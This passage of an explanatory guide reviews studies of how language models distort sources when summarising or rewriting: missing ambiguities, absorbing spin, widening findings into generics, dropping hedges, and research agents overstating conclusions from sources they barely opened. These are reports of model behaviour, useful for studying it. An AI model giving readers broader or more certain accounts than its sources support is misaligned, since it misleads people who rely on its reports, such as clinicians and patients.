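Yang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each description was ambiguous. Most of the models usually answered yes, even for the clear ones. Half of the descriptions in these comparisons were clear, as were roughly half of those the models flagged, so flagging every description would have worked about as well. Finding the unclear words was harder. On the HumanEval tasks with ambiguous grammar, GPT-4 missed the ambiguity in 31% of cases and detected it without finding its source in another 34%. In the remaining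 35%, it found the unclear words or went on to explain the possible meanings. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, so the percentages are out of date.

Asking a model which words in a memo are unclear, and what they could mean, gives the reader something to check. "Is this memo ambiguous?" is a poor question, because the answer will probably be yes whatever the memo is like. It is also worth asking for the claim list three times in separate conversations and going back to the source wherever the lists disagree. Comparing outputs matters more with documents than with code, because nobody can run a memo to see whether it works.

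Agreement between the lists proves less. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) found that taking several separate answers from a model didn't bring out the different readings of a question. Instructing a model to list every reading didn't work especially well either. For example, one passage names several states that ruled Silesia, and the question is "What other state ruled it?" The best model given only the instruction, a large version of Qwen3, found every valid answer to 50% of such ambiguous questions, and about half of the answers it listed matched none of the valid ones. A much smaller model trained for the task found every valid answer to 61%.

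A model's list of readings is likely to include some that nobody would consider and to miss some that matter. A reader can dismiss the extra ones in a few seconds. The risk of missing some is a reason to use the strongest model available and to have someone who knows the subject read the list. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger models tend to consider more of the valid answers. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) tested small models on two real requirements documents, looking for requirements that people with different backgrounds would understand differently. Their best model, GPT-4o-mini, had a recall of 0.75, where 1 would mean missing nothing. In their method, the model also proposes clearer wordings, but an analyst still has to confirm that each one matches what the system is meant to do.

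### Sources that overstate their findings

A clearly written source can still make its results sound better than they are, which is called spin in medical research. One breast cancer trial found no significant difference between two treatments in the time before the disease progressed (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = 0.43). According to the abstract's conclusion, the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, with results slightly favouring the new treatment.

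Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how 22 models respond to spin. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed to show a benefit on their main measures, each paired with a version from which researchers had removed the spin. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun versions. Among clinicians and researchers who had read the same pairs for an earlier study, the difference was only 0.71. Part of the models' difference may be justified, because removing spin sometimes meant adding results, but the human experts saw those additions too. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract, for example, reports another outcome on which the treatments didn't differ.

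The models also summarised each abstract in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin, which shows that the spin survived simplification. No people rated the summaries, and spin in the original abstracts had also affected these three models' ratings, so it is unknown how much the summaries would mislead a person.

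The models were often able to recognise spin. On average they identified it correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the gap in ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling the models whether the abstract contained spin reduced the gap less, to 1.94.

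The results were less encouraging in a wider test of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The initial gap was smaller, at 1.99 points. Telling the models which abstracts had spin cut it to 1.05, but having them look for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer trials. The researchers tested these remedies on ratings, not on summaries, so it is only a guess that asking a model to look for exaggeration first would improve a rewrite, though it takes little effort to try.

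There is also a question of what the rewrite ought to do. Repeating "at least as effective" is faithful, while leaving it out may be closer to the truth. A claim list avoids the choice by giving the result and its interpretation separate entries:

- The time before the disease progressed did not differ significantly between the treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, P = 0.43).
- The trial's authors conclude that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one.

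A rewrite that includes both lets readers see that the conclusion leans further than the numbers do.

People often give a model only the abstract, which is part of the problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave GPT-OSS 120B thousands of full articles from eight journals. The model had to identify each article's main result and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly it was claimed in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the eight journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion. Ratings differed little between sections in the humanities and social science journals.

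Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ones, reasoning that what matters is how a model reads the text. The model saw all three sections at once, so the study doesn't show what it would write from the abstract alone. The study also covers only one model and one publisher. It does support giving the model the whole document and recording where each claim appears. If a method "improves" accuracy in the abstract but "may improve" accuracy in some settings in the discussion, the list should show these as two entries.

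### Errors in the source

Suppose the buffer memo had given the same counts but said that timeouts were down by 60%. The counts work out at 40%, but the memo doesn't show which number is wrong. Perhaps the percentage is right and someone mistyped the 50. A helpful model might silently change 60 to 40, which would remove the only sign that the author needs to look at the data again.

As with the wrong date for Einstein's Nobel Prize, the claim list should keep the error and note the problem beside it: "down by 60% [the counts given work out at 40%]". The discrepancy should then be raised with the author along with the other questions. If the rewrite must go out before the author replies, it should include the note, and readers may reasonably trust the rest of the memo a little less.

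Marking also matters because models can "correct" things that were right. Foster and colleagues found that models often gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording, and missed changes to well-known passages. On questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, the 17 models scored an average of 25%. Those questions were mostly literary and linguistic puzzles, but technical documents also contain many odd-looking details that are intentional, such as a non-standard voltage or a test run at an unusual temperature. If a model silently replaces one with the usual value, the result looks more plausible than the source.

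The person asking can also introduce an error by building a false assumption into the request. One of the benchmark's questions asks how a speech shows Othello's jealousy, although he has no suspicions yet at that point in the play. Similarly, "Summarise how the memo shows that the buffer works" assumes that the memo shows this, which it may not. "List what the memo claims about the buffer" avoids that assumption.

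A model can correct ordinary spelling mistakes without noting them, since a rewrite full of such notes would be hard to read. It should flag apparent mistakes in names, commands, part numbers and units but leave them unchanged, because one letter can matter there. Changing "mW" to "MW", for example, turns milliwatts into megawatts. Once the author confirms a mistake, someone should correct the source too, or the next person who asks for a summary will get the same error.

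## Findings stated more broadly than in the source

The claim list has a column for scope because a rewrite can widen a finding while keeping every number in it. Researchers have looked for three small changes of wording that do this:

- A claim about particular cases becomes a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "60 of the 100" to limit it. "The drug helped 60 of the 100 patients" becomes "the drug helps patients", which could mean some patients, most or all of them.
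- The past tense becomes the present. "Timeouts fell" reports what happened, while "timeouts fall" describes what happens in general.
- A description becomes a recommendation. "Patients who took the drug had fewer heart attacks" becomes "doctors should prescribe the drug".

The tempting rewrite of the buffer memo makes the first two changes in the words "cuts timeouts". In the memo, timeouts "were down" in three staging runs. In the rewrite, the claim covers every system that uses the new buffer, including customers' systems, for which the memo has no results. The 40% is still there, which makes the sentence look careful. ("Cuts" also makes the buffer the cause, which is a separate fault.)

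The rewrite makes the third change, turning a forecast into advice, only if the author meant the ambiguous "should" as a prediction.

### How often models widen findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models dating from 2023 to early 2025. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full articles reporting clinical studies.

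One of the medical abstracts was about the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Its conclusion gave the two weekly doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the patients' other treatments, and reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary omitted the doses and the period, and described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

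Two researchers labelled each source and summary "generalised" if any of its statements about results was generic, in the present tense or a recommendation, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, labelled 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

The study counts overgeneralisation in two ways. A specific overgeneralisation is a generalised summary of a restricted source. The overall figure is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised sources, which works out as

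overall = summaries that widened − summaries that narrowed.

For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained generalised findings, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. ChatGPT-4o had widened the findings of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3, which gives the net increase of 45.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figure. Claude 2 summarised all 200 abstracts, 108 of which were generalised, and 105 of its summaries were generalised. The totals are close even though it widened 10 abstracts and narrowed 13. The 13 narrowed summaries do not help someone who acts on one of the 10 widened ones.

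Both counts are also limited because a source that is already generalised can't count as widened. Only 80 of the medical abstracts restricted their findings. ChatGPT-4o widened 60% of those, and LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 of them, or 89%.

The table shows the overall figures for the medical abstracts under three prompts: a simple request for a summary, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

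| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
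| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | not tested | not tested |

The study's best-known result, that models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, covers only ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek. The Claude models overgeneralised in about zero to 20% of cases, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That description is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its 20% rate is one point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that did overgeneralise.

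They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is true of the LLaMA models and of ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Asking for accuracy

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies made the results worse for most of the models. ChatGPT-4o's figure rose from 45% to 60% and DeepSeek's from 26% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The effect therefore depends on the model, and a current model may not respond in the same way as any of these.

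Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction to avoid inaccuracy may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, though they have not tested this. The wording may also have been too vague. "The drug helps patients" is not inaccurate in the everyday sense, so the instruction doesn't clearly rule it out. That could explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse. Summaries generated at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's wording least random, had fewer generalised conclusions, though studies conflict on whether this setting helps.

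### Comparison with expert summaries

Experts had already summarised the 100 clinical articles for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as five times as many summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries were generalised, their odds would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to 76% of the models' summaries, or not quite twice as many. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of counts can be much larger. LLaMA 3.3's summaries of abstracts had an odds ratio of 39 compared with the abstracts themselves,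 but in the medical set 89 summaries and 20 abstracts were generalised, a ratio of about four and a half.

The odds ratio of 4.85 is also an average over very different models. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison included no Claude model. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but these experts were specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee expect that press officers and marketing staff might exaggerate more.

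Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* itself overstates the study it describes. It reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the researchers measured whether conclusions were broader than the source and deliberately did not judge their accuracy. The 73% figure also comes from one model given one of the study's three requests.

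### Whether a broader claim is always a fault

Before any model summarised them, 54% of the abstracts were already generalised. Since this was true of 20 of the 100 medical abstracts, it must have been true of 88 of the 100 from general science journals, which left the models little room to widen the claims in that half. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, produced 91 generalised summaries of the 100 science abstracts, an overall figure of only 3%. The high rates come from sources with carefully limited claims. The buffer memo, which uses the past tense and reports three runs, is more like those sources.

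*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in papers that evaluate AI extend a finding about a particular model to "AI" as a whole. A faithful summary of such a paper will repeat the broad claim. To narrow the claim, a reader needs the paper's methods section and the names of the models.

Another objection is that some generalisations are justified. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are unusually cautious, that authors routinely go further in their discussion sections, and that people expect a summary to interpret to some degree. Some of the cases the study counted are mild. In one abstract, researchers wrote that their results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for them. The coders counted this as turning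 a description into a recommendation, though few doctors would act differently on the two sentences.

Abstracts may not be more cautious than the rest of a paper. Thelwall found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, although stronger wording doesn't necessarily make a claim broader.

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the text's own claims, though they accept that some generalisations are justified and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. Their standard is right when readers will hold the original author to what the rewrite says. A model can still add the broader claim, but in a separate sentence marked as its own inference.

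The present tense is acceptable when a statement is meant to cover every case, as in a specification that reads "The pump stops when air enters the line". The same sentence is an overgeneralisation when the source is a report that the pump stopped in two tests.

### How readers understand generic claims

The coding also doesn't show whether the broader wording misleads anyone. If readers take "the drug helps patients" as shorthand for "the drug helped the patients in this trial", it does little harm.

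In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly people interpret scientific conclusions. They recruited 192 laypeople (people with no degree above a bachelor's) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions. Six were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate chats each.

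Averaged over people and models, conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than generics. The wording alone therefore affects how widely a finding seems to apply, although a third of a point is a modest effect. The groups also differed in how they rated the same generics:

- Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower.
- ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher.

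A psychologist approving a plain-language version of their own work may accept a generic because it seems suitably modest, while the intended readers take it to cover far more cases. Expertise in another field may not help much. The 39 scientists and scholars from outside psychology and biomedicine did not rate the generics significantly differently from laypeople, though 39 is a small sample.

Changing generic claims back to the past tense is only a partial remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee proposed in 2025 that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. In the later study, moving from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by almost half a point more than laypeople's. Laypeople still applied past-tense findings quite widely, and Peters and colleagues now doubt that the past tense reliably prevents overgeneralisation. Participants did, however, find past-tense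 conclusions slightly more credible than generics.

The study's results may also help explain why models write generics. When asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size, ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its 50 chats. Only 6% of the people who answered chose it, and most preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's, yet an earlier DeepSeek model had one of the highest rates of overgeneralisation in 2025, so a model's stated preference does not reliably predict what it will write.

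These results only partly answer the objection. They show that readers notice the difference between a generic claim and a narrower one, but not that generic claims give them false beliefs, because some of the findings may apply to nearly everyone. The participants also saw each sentence by itself, whereas the reader of a summary might find the missing limits a line later.

### Results from newer models

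The best newer studies measure related things, and no result from 2026 can simply replace the 26–73% figure. Grawitch tried the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. The test covered only one document, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. A model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims and agreed well with two human annotators. It classed between 0.7% and 3.6% of each model's quoted claims as "scope inflation", such as applying advice for people with diabetes to all patients. The rate was 1.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7% for GPT-5.4.

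Most of this large apparent improvement could come from differences in method. Guidelines already consist largely of general recommendations, so two of the three changes had little chance to occur. The models also had to find a quotation for every claim as they wrote. The percentages are for single claims, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee labelled whole summaries. If 2% of claims are too broad and the errors are independent, a summary with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

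The results are much worse when a model writes a long report from many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and cite them. For each main conclusion, a model gathered the evidence for and against it from the cited documents, then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT 5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

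The researchers repeatedly saw three patterns, one of which was findings stated more broadly than in the source. For instance, one report stated that a type of AI model needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, but the cited papers showed these advantages only in particular comparisons. The score also counts excessive certainty and missing counter-evidence, so it is not a rate of overgeneralisation alone. It may also be too harsh, since a human annotator agreed with the scoring model on only 62% of the conclusions it marked as misleading.

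The systems had barely read their sources, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues tried to reduce misleading conclusions by giving two of the models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were still misleading.

| Condition | GPT 5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
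| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Someone who pastes a whole memo into a chat still has to give the right instruction. Asking for "no inaccuracies" worked poorly in 2025, so it is probably better to name the changes to avoid: "For each result, name the tests it comes from, keep the past tense, and recommend only what the author recommends." Nobody has tested that exact wording. Naming the tests is probably the most important part, since laypeople read even past-tense claims broadly.

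For the buffer memo, a good answer would begin "In three staging runs with the new buffer on, there were about 40% fewer timeouts than before." This is ten words longer than "The new buffer cuts timeouts by 40%" and almost as easy to read. The answer would still need to mention the doubt about run 2.

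## Findings stated with more certainty than in the source

A rewrite can keep the scope of a finding but state it with more certainty than the author did. According to the buffer memo, run 2 had older firmware, "so it may not count". The rewrite "Run 2 does not count because it had the older firmware" keeps the run and the reason but removes the author's doubt. A reader would then discard run 2 and work with a 34% fall in timeouts instead of 40%.

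Writers show how sure they are in several ways. Hedges such as "may", "could" and "probably" do it directly. Verbs do it too, since results that "suggest" something commit the author to less than results that "show" it. Phrases such as "according to" and "Priya thinks" make somebody else responsible for the claim. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, sorted the wording that doctors use about a possible diagnosis into five levels:

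| Level | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "ruled out" |
| Probably present | "likely", "suspicious for" |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "difficult to assess" |
| Not asserted | "rule out", "follow up for" |

A single letter can change how certain a statement is. "Rule out pneumonia" is an instruction to check for it, while "ruled out pneumonia" means the patient doesn't have it.

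*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. A sentence in the report described extra space behind the breastbone and named COPD, a chronic lung disease, as one of several possible explanations. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD. A doctor relying on the paraphrase could start treating COPD too soon.

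Some of their other examples involve no hedge. One paper concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that they "significantly reduced" it, which turns an expectation into a result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves". Certainty distortion also includes making a claim less certain, as when a model changed exercise advice from "is recommended" to "It is suggested".

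Dropping a hedge matters because people read a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The test was small and its questions were about capital cities, but the wording of a rewritten report gives readers the same cues.

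### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. Belem and colleagues define the certainty difference between a source and its rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite expresses more certainty than the source, and a negative δ means it expresses less. The distortion rate is the share of source–rewrite pairs in which δ is not zero.

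Scoring the certainty of each text separately works badly. An older program gave a score of 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini compare the certainty of the two texts side by side, without labelling which was the source. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and they counted a pair as a tie if the two answers picked different texts as more certain.

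To test this judge, the researchers asked 129 people to compare 20 pairs each, from a set of 240. People often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's answers and the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person, but people judge certainty differently from one another.

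The judge is also better at detecting a difference in certainty than at detecting that there is none. The researchers tested an earlier version, which had three possible answers, on pairs of texts whose certainty they had controlled. It identified 99 of 100 pairs in which the certainty had gone down and 91 of 100 in which it had gone up. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated only 62 as ties. It reported a change in 13, and its answer for the other 25 depended on the order of the texts. Some of the distortion reported below is probably noise from the judge, which matters most where the rates of distortion are low.

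### How often models change the certainty

The main test used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific ones in the style of the *New York Times* and the X-ray ones in simpler language. The table gives the distortion rates.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
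|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes are slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge had marked "clearly" different, the rates for news style fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 75%" is therefore a poor guide to how often a rewrite would change someone's decision.

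The instructions may partly explain the lower rates for X-ray sentences. For scientific paraphrases, the models had to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace many of its hedges. The X-ray paraphrase had no such rule, and the simplification prompt asked the models to keep all clinical information. Belem and colleagues also suggest that a model has probably been trained on many similar scientific claims and may reproduce their wording, whereas it has no prior information about an individual patient's chest.

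Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. There were exceptions:

- GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced on the scientific sentences.
- On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.
- Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

The tilt survives the stricter count, where four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases in news style.

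Hedged sentences changed the most. Four of the models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain quarter of scientific sentences. This is partly unavoidable, because hedged sentences have more room to become more certain. But if that were the only reason, the models would have lowered the certainty of the most certain quarter about as often, and they did so for only 20–50% of those sentences. For a memo full of "may" and "thinks", the rate of increased certainty is likely to be closer to the rate for hedged sentences than to the average.

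Journalists also drop hedges. Belem and colleagues used the same judge on human-written news sentences about the same findings, and it detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of them. That is about half the rate of the best model in the table, but the comparison isn't controlled. The journalists may have known more about the research than one sentence from the paper, and they weren't asked to rewrite that sentence. The researchers also kept only findings whose news version was a close match, which may have excluded the loosest reporting. The figure is some evidence that models do more than reproduce the average habits of journalists. To show that models do worse than journalists, a study would have to give both the same sentences and instructions.

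### Larger models and whole documents

Larger models did better in some families. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the level of certainty in 74.8% of its news-style rewrites, compared with 55.7% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus did hardly better than Haiku. In news style, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 69.5%, was only slightly better than Flash-Lite. The full GPT-5.4 had a news-style rate of 46.1%, much like the smallest version's, but it lowered certainty in about 31% of its rewrites and raised it in only 15%. All these models have since been replaced.

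For whole documents, the judge matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared the two. Certainty changed in 15.0–24.8% of the matched claims from 500 scientific abstracts and in 2.0–5.0% of the matched sentences from 800 X-ray reports. In the abstracts, certainty increased 3 to 11 times as often as it decreased.

These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but the chance of at least one change grows with the number of claims, as it does with overgeneralisation. If each claim has a 20% chance of being changed, a rewrite of six findings has about a 74% chance of changing at least one. The method also doesn't count hedged claims that the rewrite leaves out. Nobody has compared the document-level judge with human readers, and Belem and colleagues present these results as initial evidence.

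Du and colleagues found far higher rates in 1,200 hospital documents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the documents as summaries for the next clinician and as plain versions for the patient. Where a rewrite still mentioned a condition from the source, it kept the original level of certainty only 34–46% of the time. It stated the condition as definite in 38–45% of cases and made the wording less certain in about 1–2%. The versions for patients did worse than the summaries for clinicians, and patients are less able to check them.

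Part of the gap between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence of an X-ray report, and most of those are plain observations. Du and colleagues counted only conditions that came with one of the phrases on their lists, in documents selected for a wide range of such phrases. Software found the phrases, and two reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so this study's results aren't only about hedges. The direction of the errors is the same in both studies, but neither gives a rate that would apply to an office memo.

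Repeated rewriting can also make findings progressively more certain. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases and compared each version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs), then became "may be present" and finally "are present". Most of the change in the scientific sentences happened in the first round. The X-ray sentences had more hedges to remove, about three times as many per 100 words, partly because the researchers had selected half of them for their uncertainty.

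### Why models drop hedges

Rewrites sound more certain partly because they are shorter. A hedge is easy to cut because the sentence still works without it, as when "It may be the cache" becomes "It is the cache". Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources. But among news-style rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised the certainty in 45–55% of cases.

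Models may also have learned each genre's habits from their training text. Science journalism favours confident statements, while radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. This fits the high rates for news style and Claude and Gemini's use there of phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". It explains the scientific paraphrases less well, because academic writers hedge a lot and a model imitating them should keep the hedges.

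Another proposed cause is training on human preferences. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the language model learns to avoid hedging.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of a bias against hedging at each stage of preference training. Models without this training used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models with it did the opposite. One reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters showed a much smaller bias, with hedges in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. They slightly preferred plain text to both hedged and emphatic text.

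Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, report that the problem persists in newer reward models. All five models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Most of this evidence comes from answering questions, which involves the model's own doubt rather than that of an author whose work it is rewriting. Some of the human choices were between summaries, but the percentages also include choices between other kinds of text. Preference training remains a plausible cause, but no study here tests it directly by comparing rewrites by the same model before and after training. GPT-5.4's caution in news style also suggests that such training doesn't always push towards certainty.

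Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they doubt. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how strongly, then compared the answers with the changes in the rewrites. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1), so the models' own beliefs don't seem to be the main problem.

Misunderstanding the hedges doesn't explain the problem well either. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and asked which of the five levels of certainty each one expressed. It was right 78.4% of the time, yet it kept the level in fewer than half of its ordinary rewrites. It had the most trouble with "possible", the level of the memo's "may not count".

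*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges became rarer in abstracts of machine-learning papers after language models became common. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. Many authors in this field use language models, which may have removed hedges from their drafts, but authors may have changed their style for other reasons.

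### Asking a model to keep the author's certainty

Instructions in the prompt can reduce this distortion. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for the scientific sentences, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

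The instruction about certainty changed the direction of the errors more than their number. With only the first two instructions, the paraphrases still tended to be more certain than their sources. Once the third was added, 19.4% were more certain and about 20.7% were less certain. By this judge's count, a rewrite still had about a 40% chance of changing the certainty, and a reader could no longer guess the direction. A developer who looked only at averages might think the bias had been corrected.

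Du and colleagues had more success when they gave the models a fuller instruction to use only information from the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of conditions that kept their level of certainty rose from about 43–46% to 56–63% in the clinicians' summaries, but only from 34–39% to 43–48% in the patients' versions. Describing the error seems to help, as it did with overgeneralisation, but less so when the models are also asked for plain language.

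It may be better to give the model the exact words to keep. The claim list already records how certain each claim is, so the request can say "Keep 'may not count' and 'Priya thinks' as they are." Anyone can then check the result by searching the rewrite for those words. Neither study tried this, and the scientific paraphrase prompt did nearly the opposite by discouraging copying. The memo was already clear about run 2, so a good rewrite would keep almost exactly what the author wrote: "Run 2 had the older firmware, so it may not count."

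### Whether a lower temperature helps

People who use models through a programming interface can often change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

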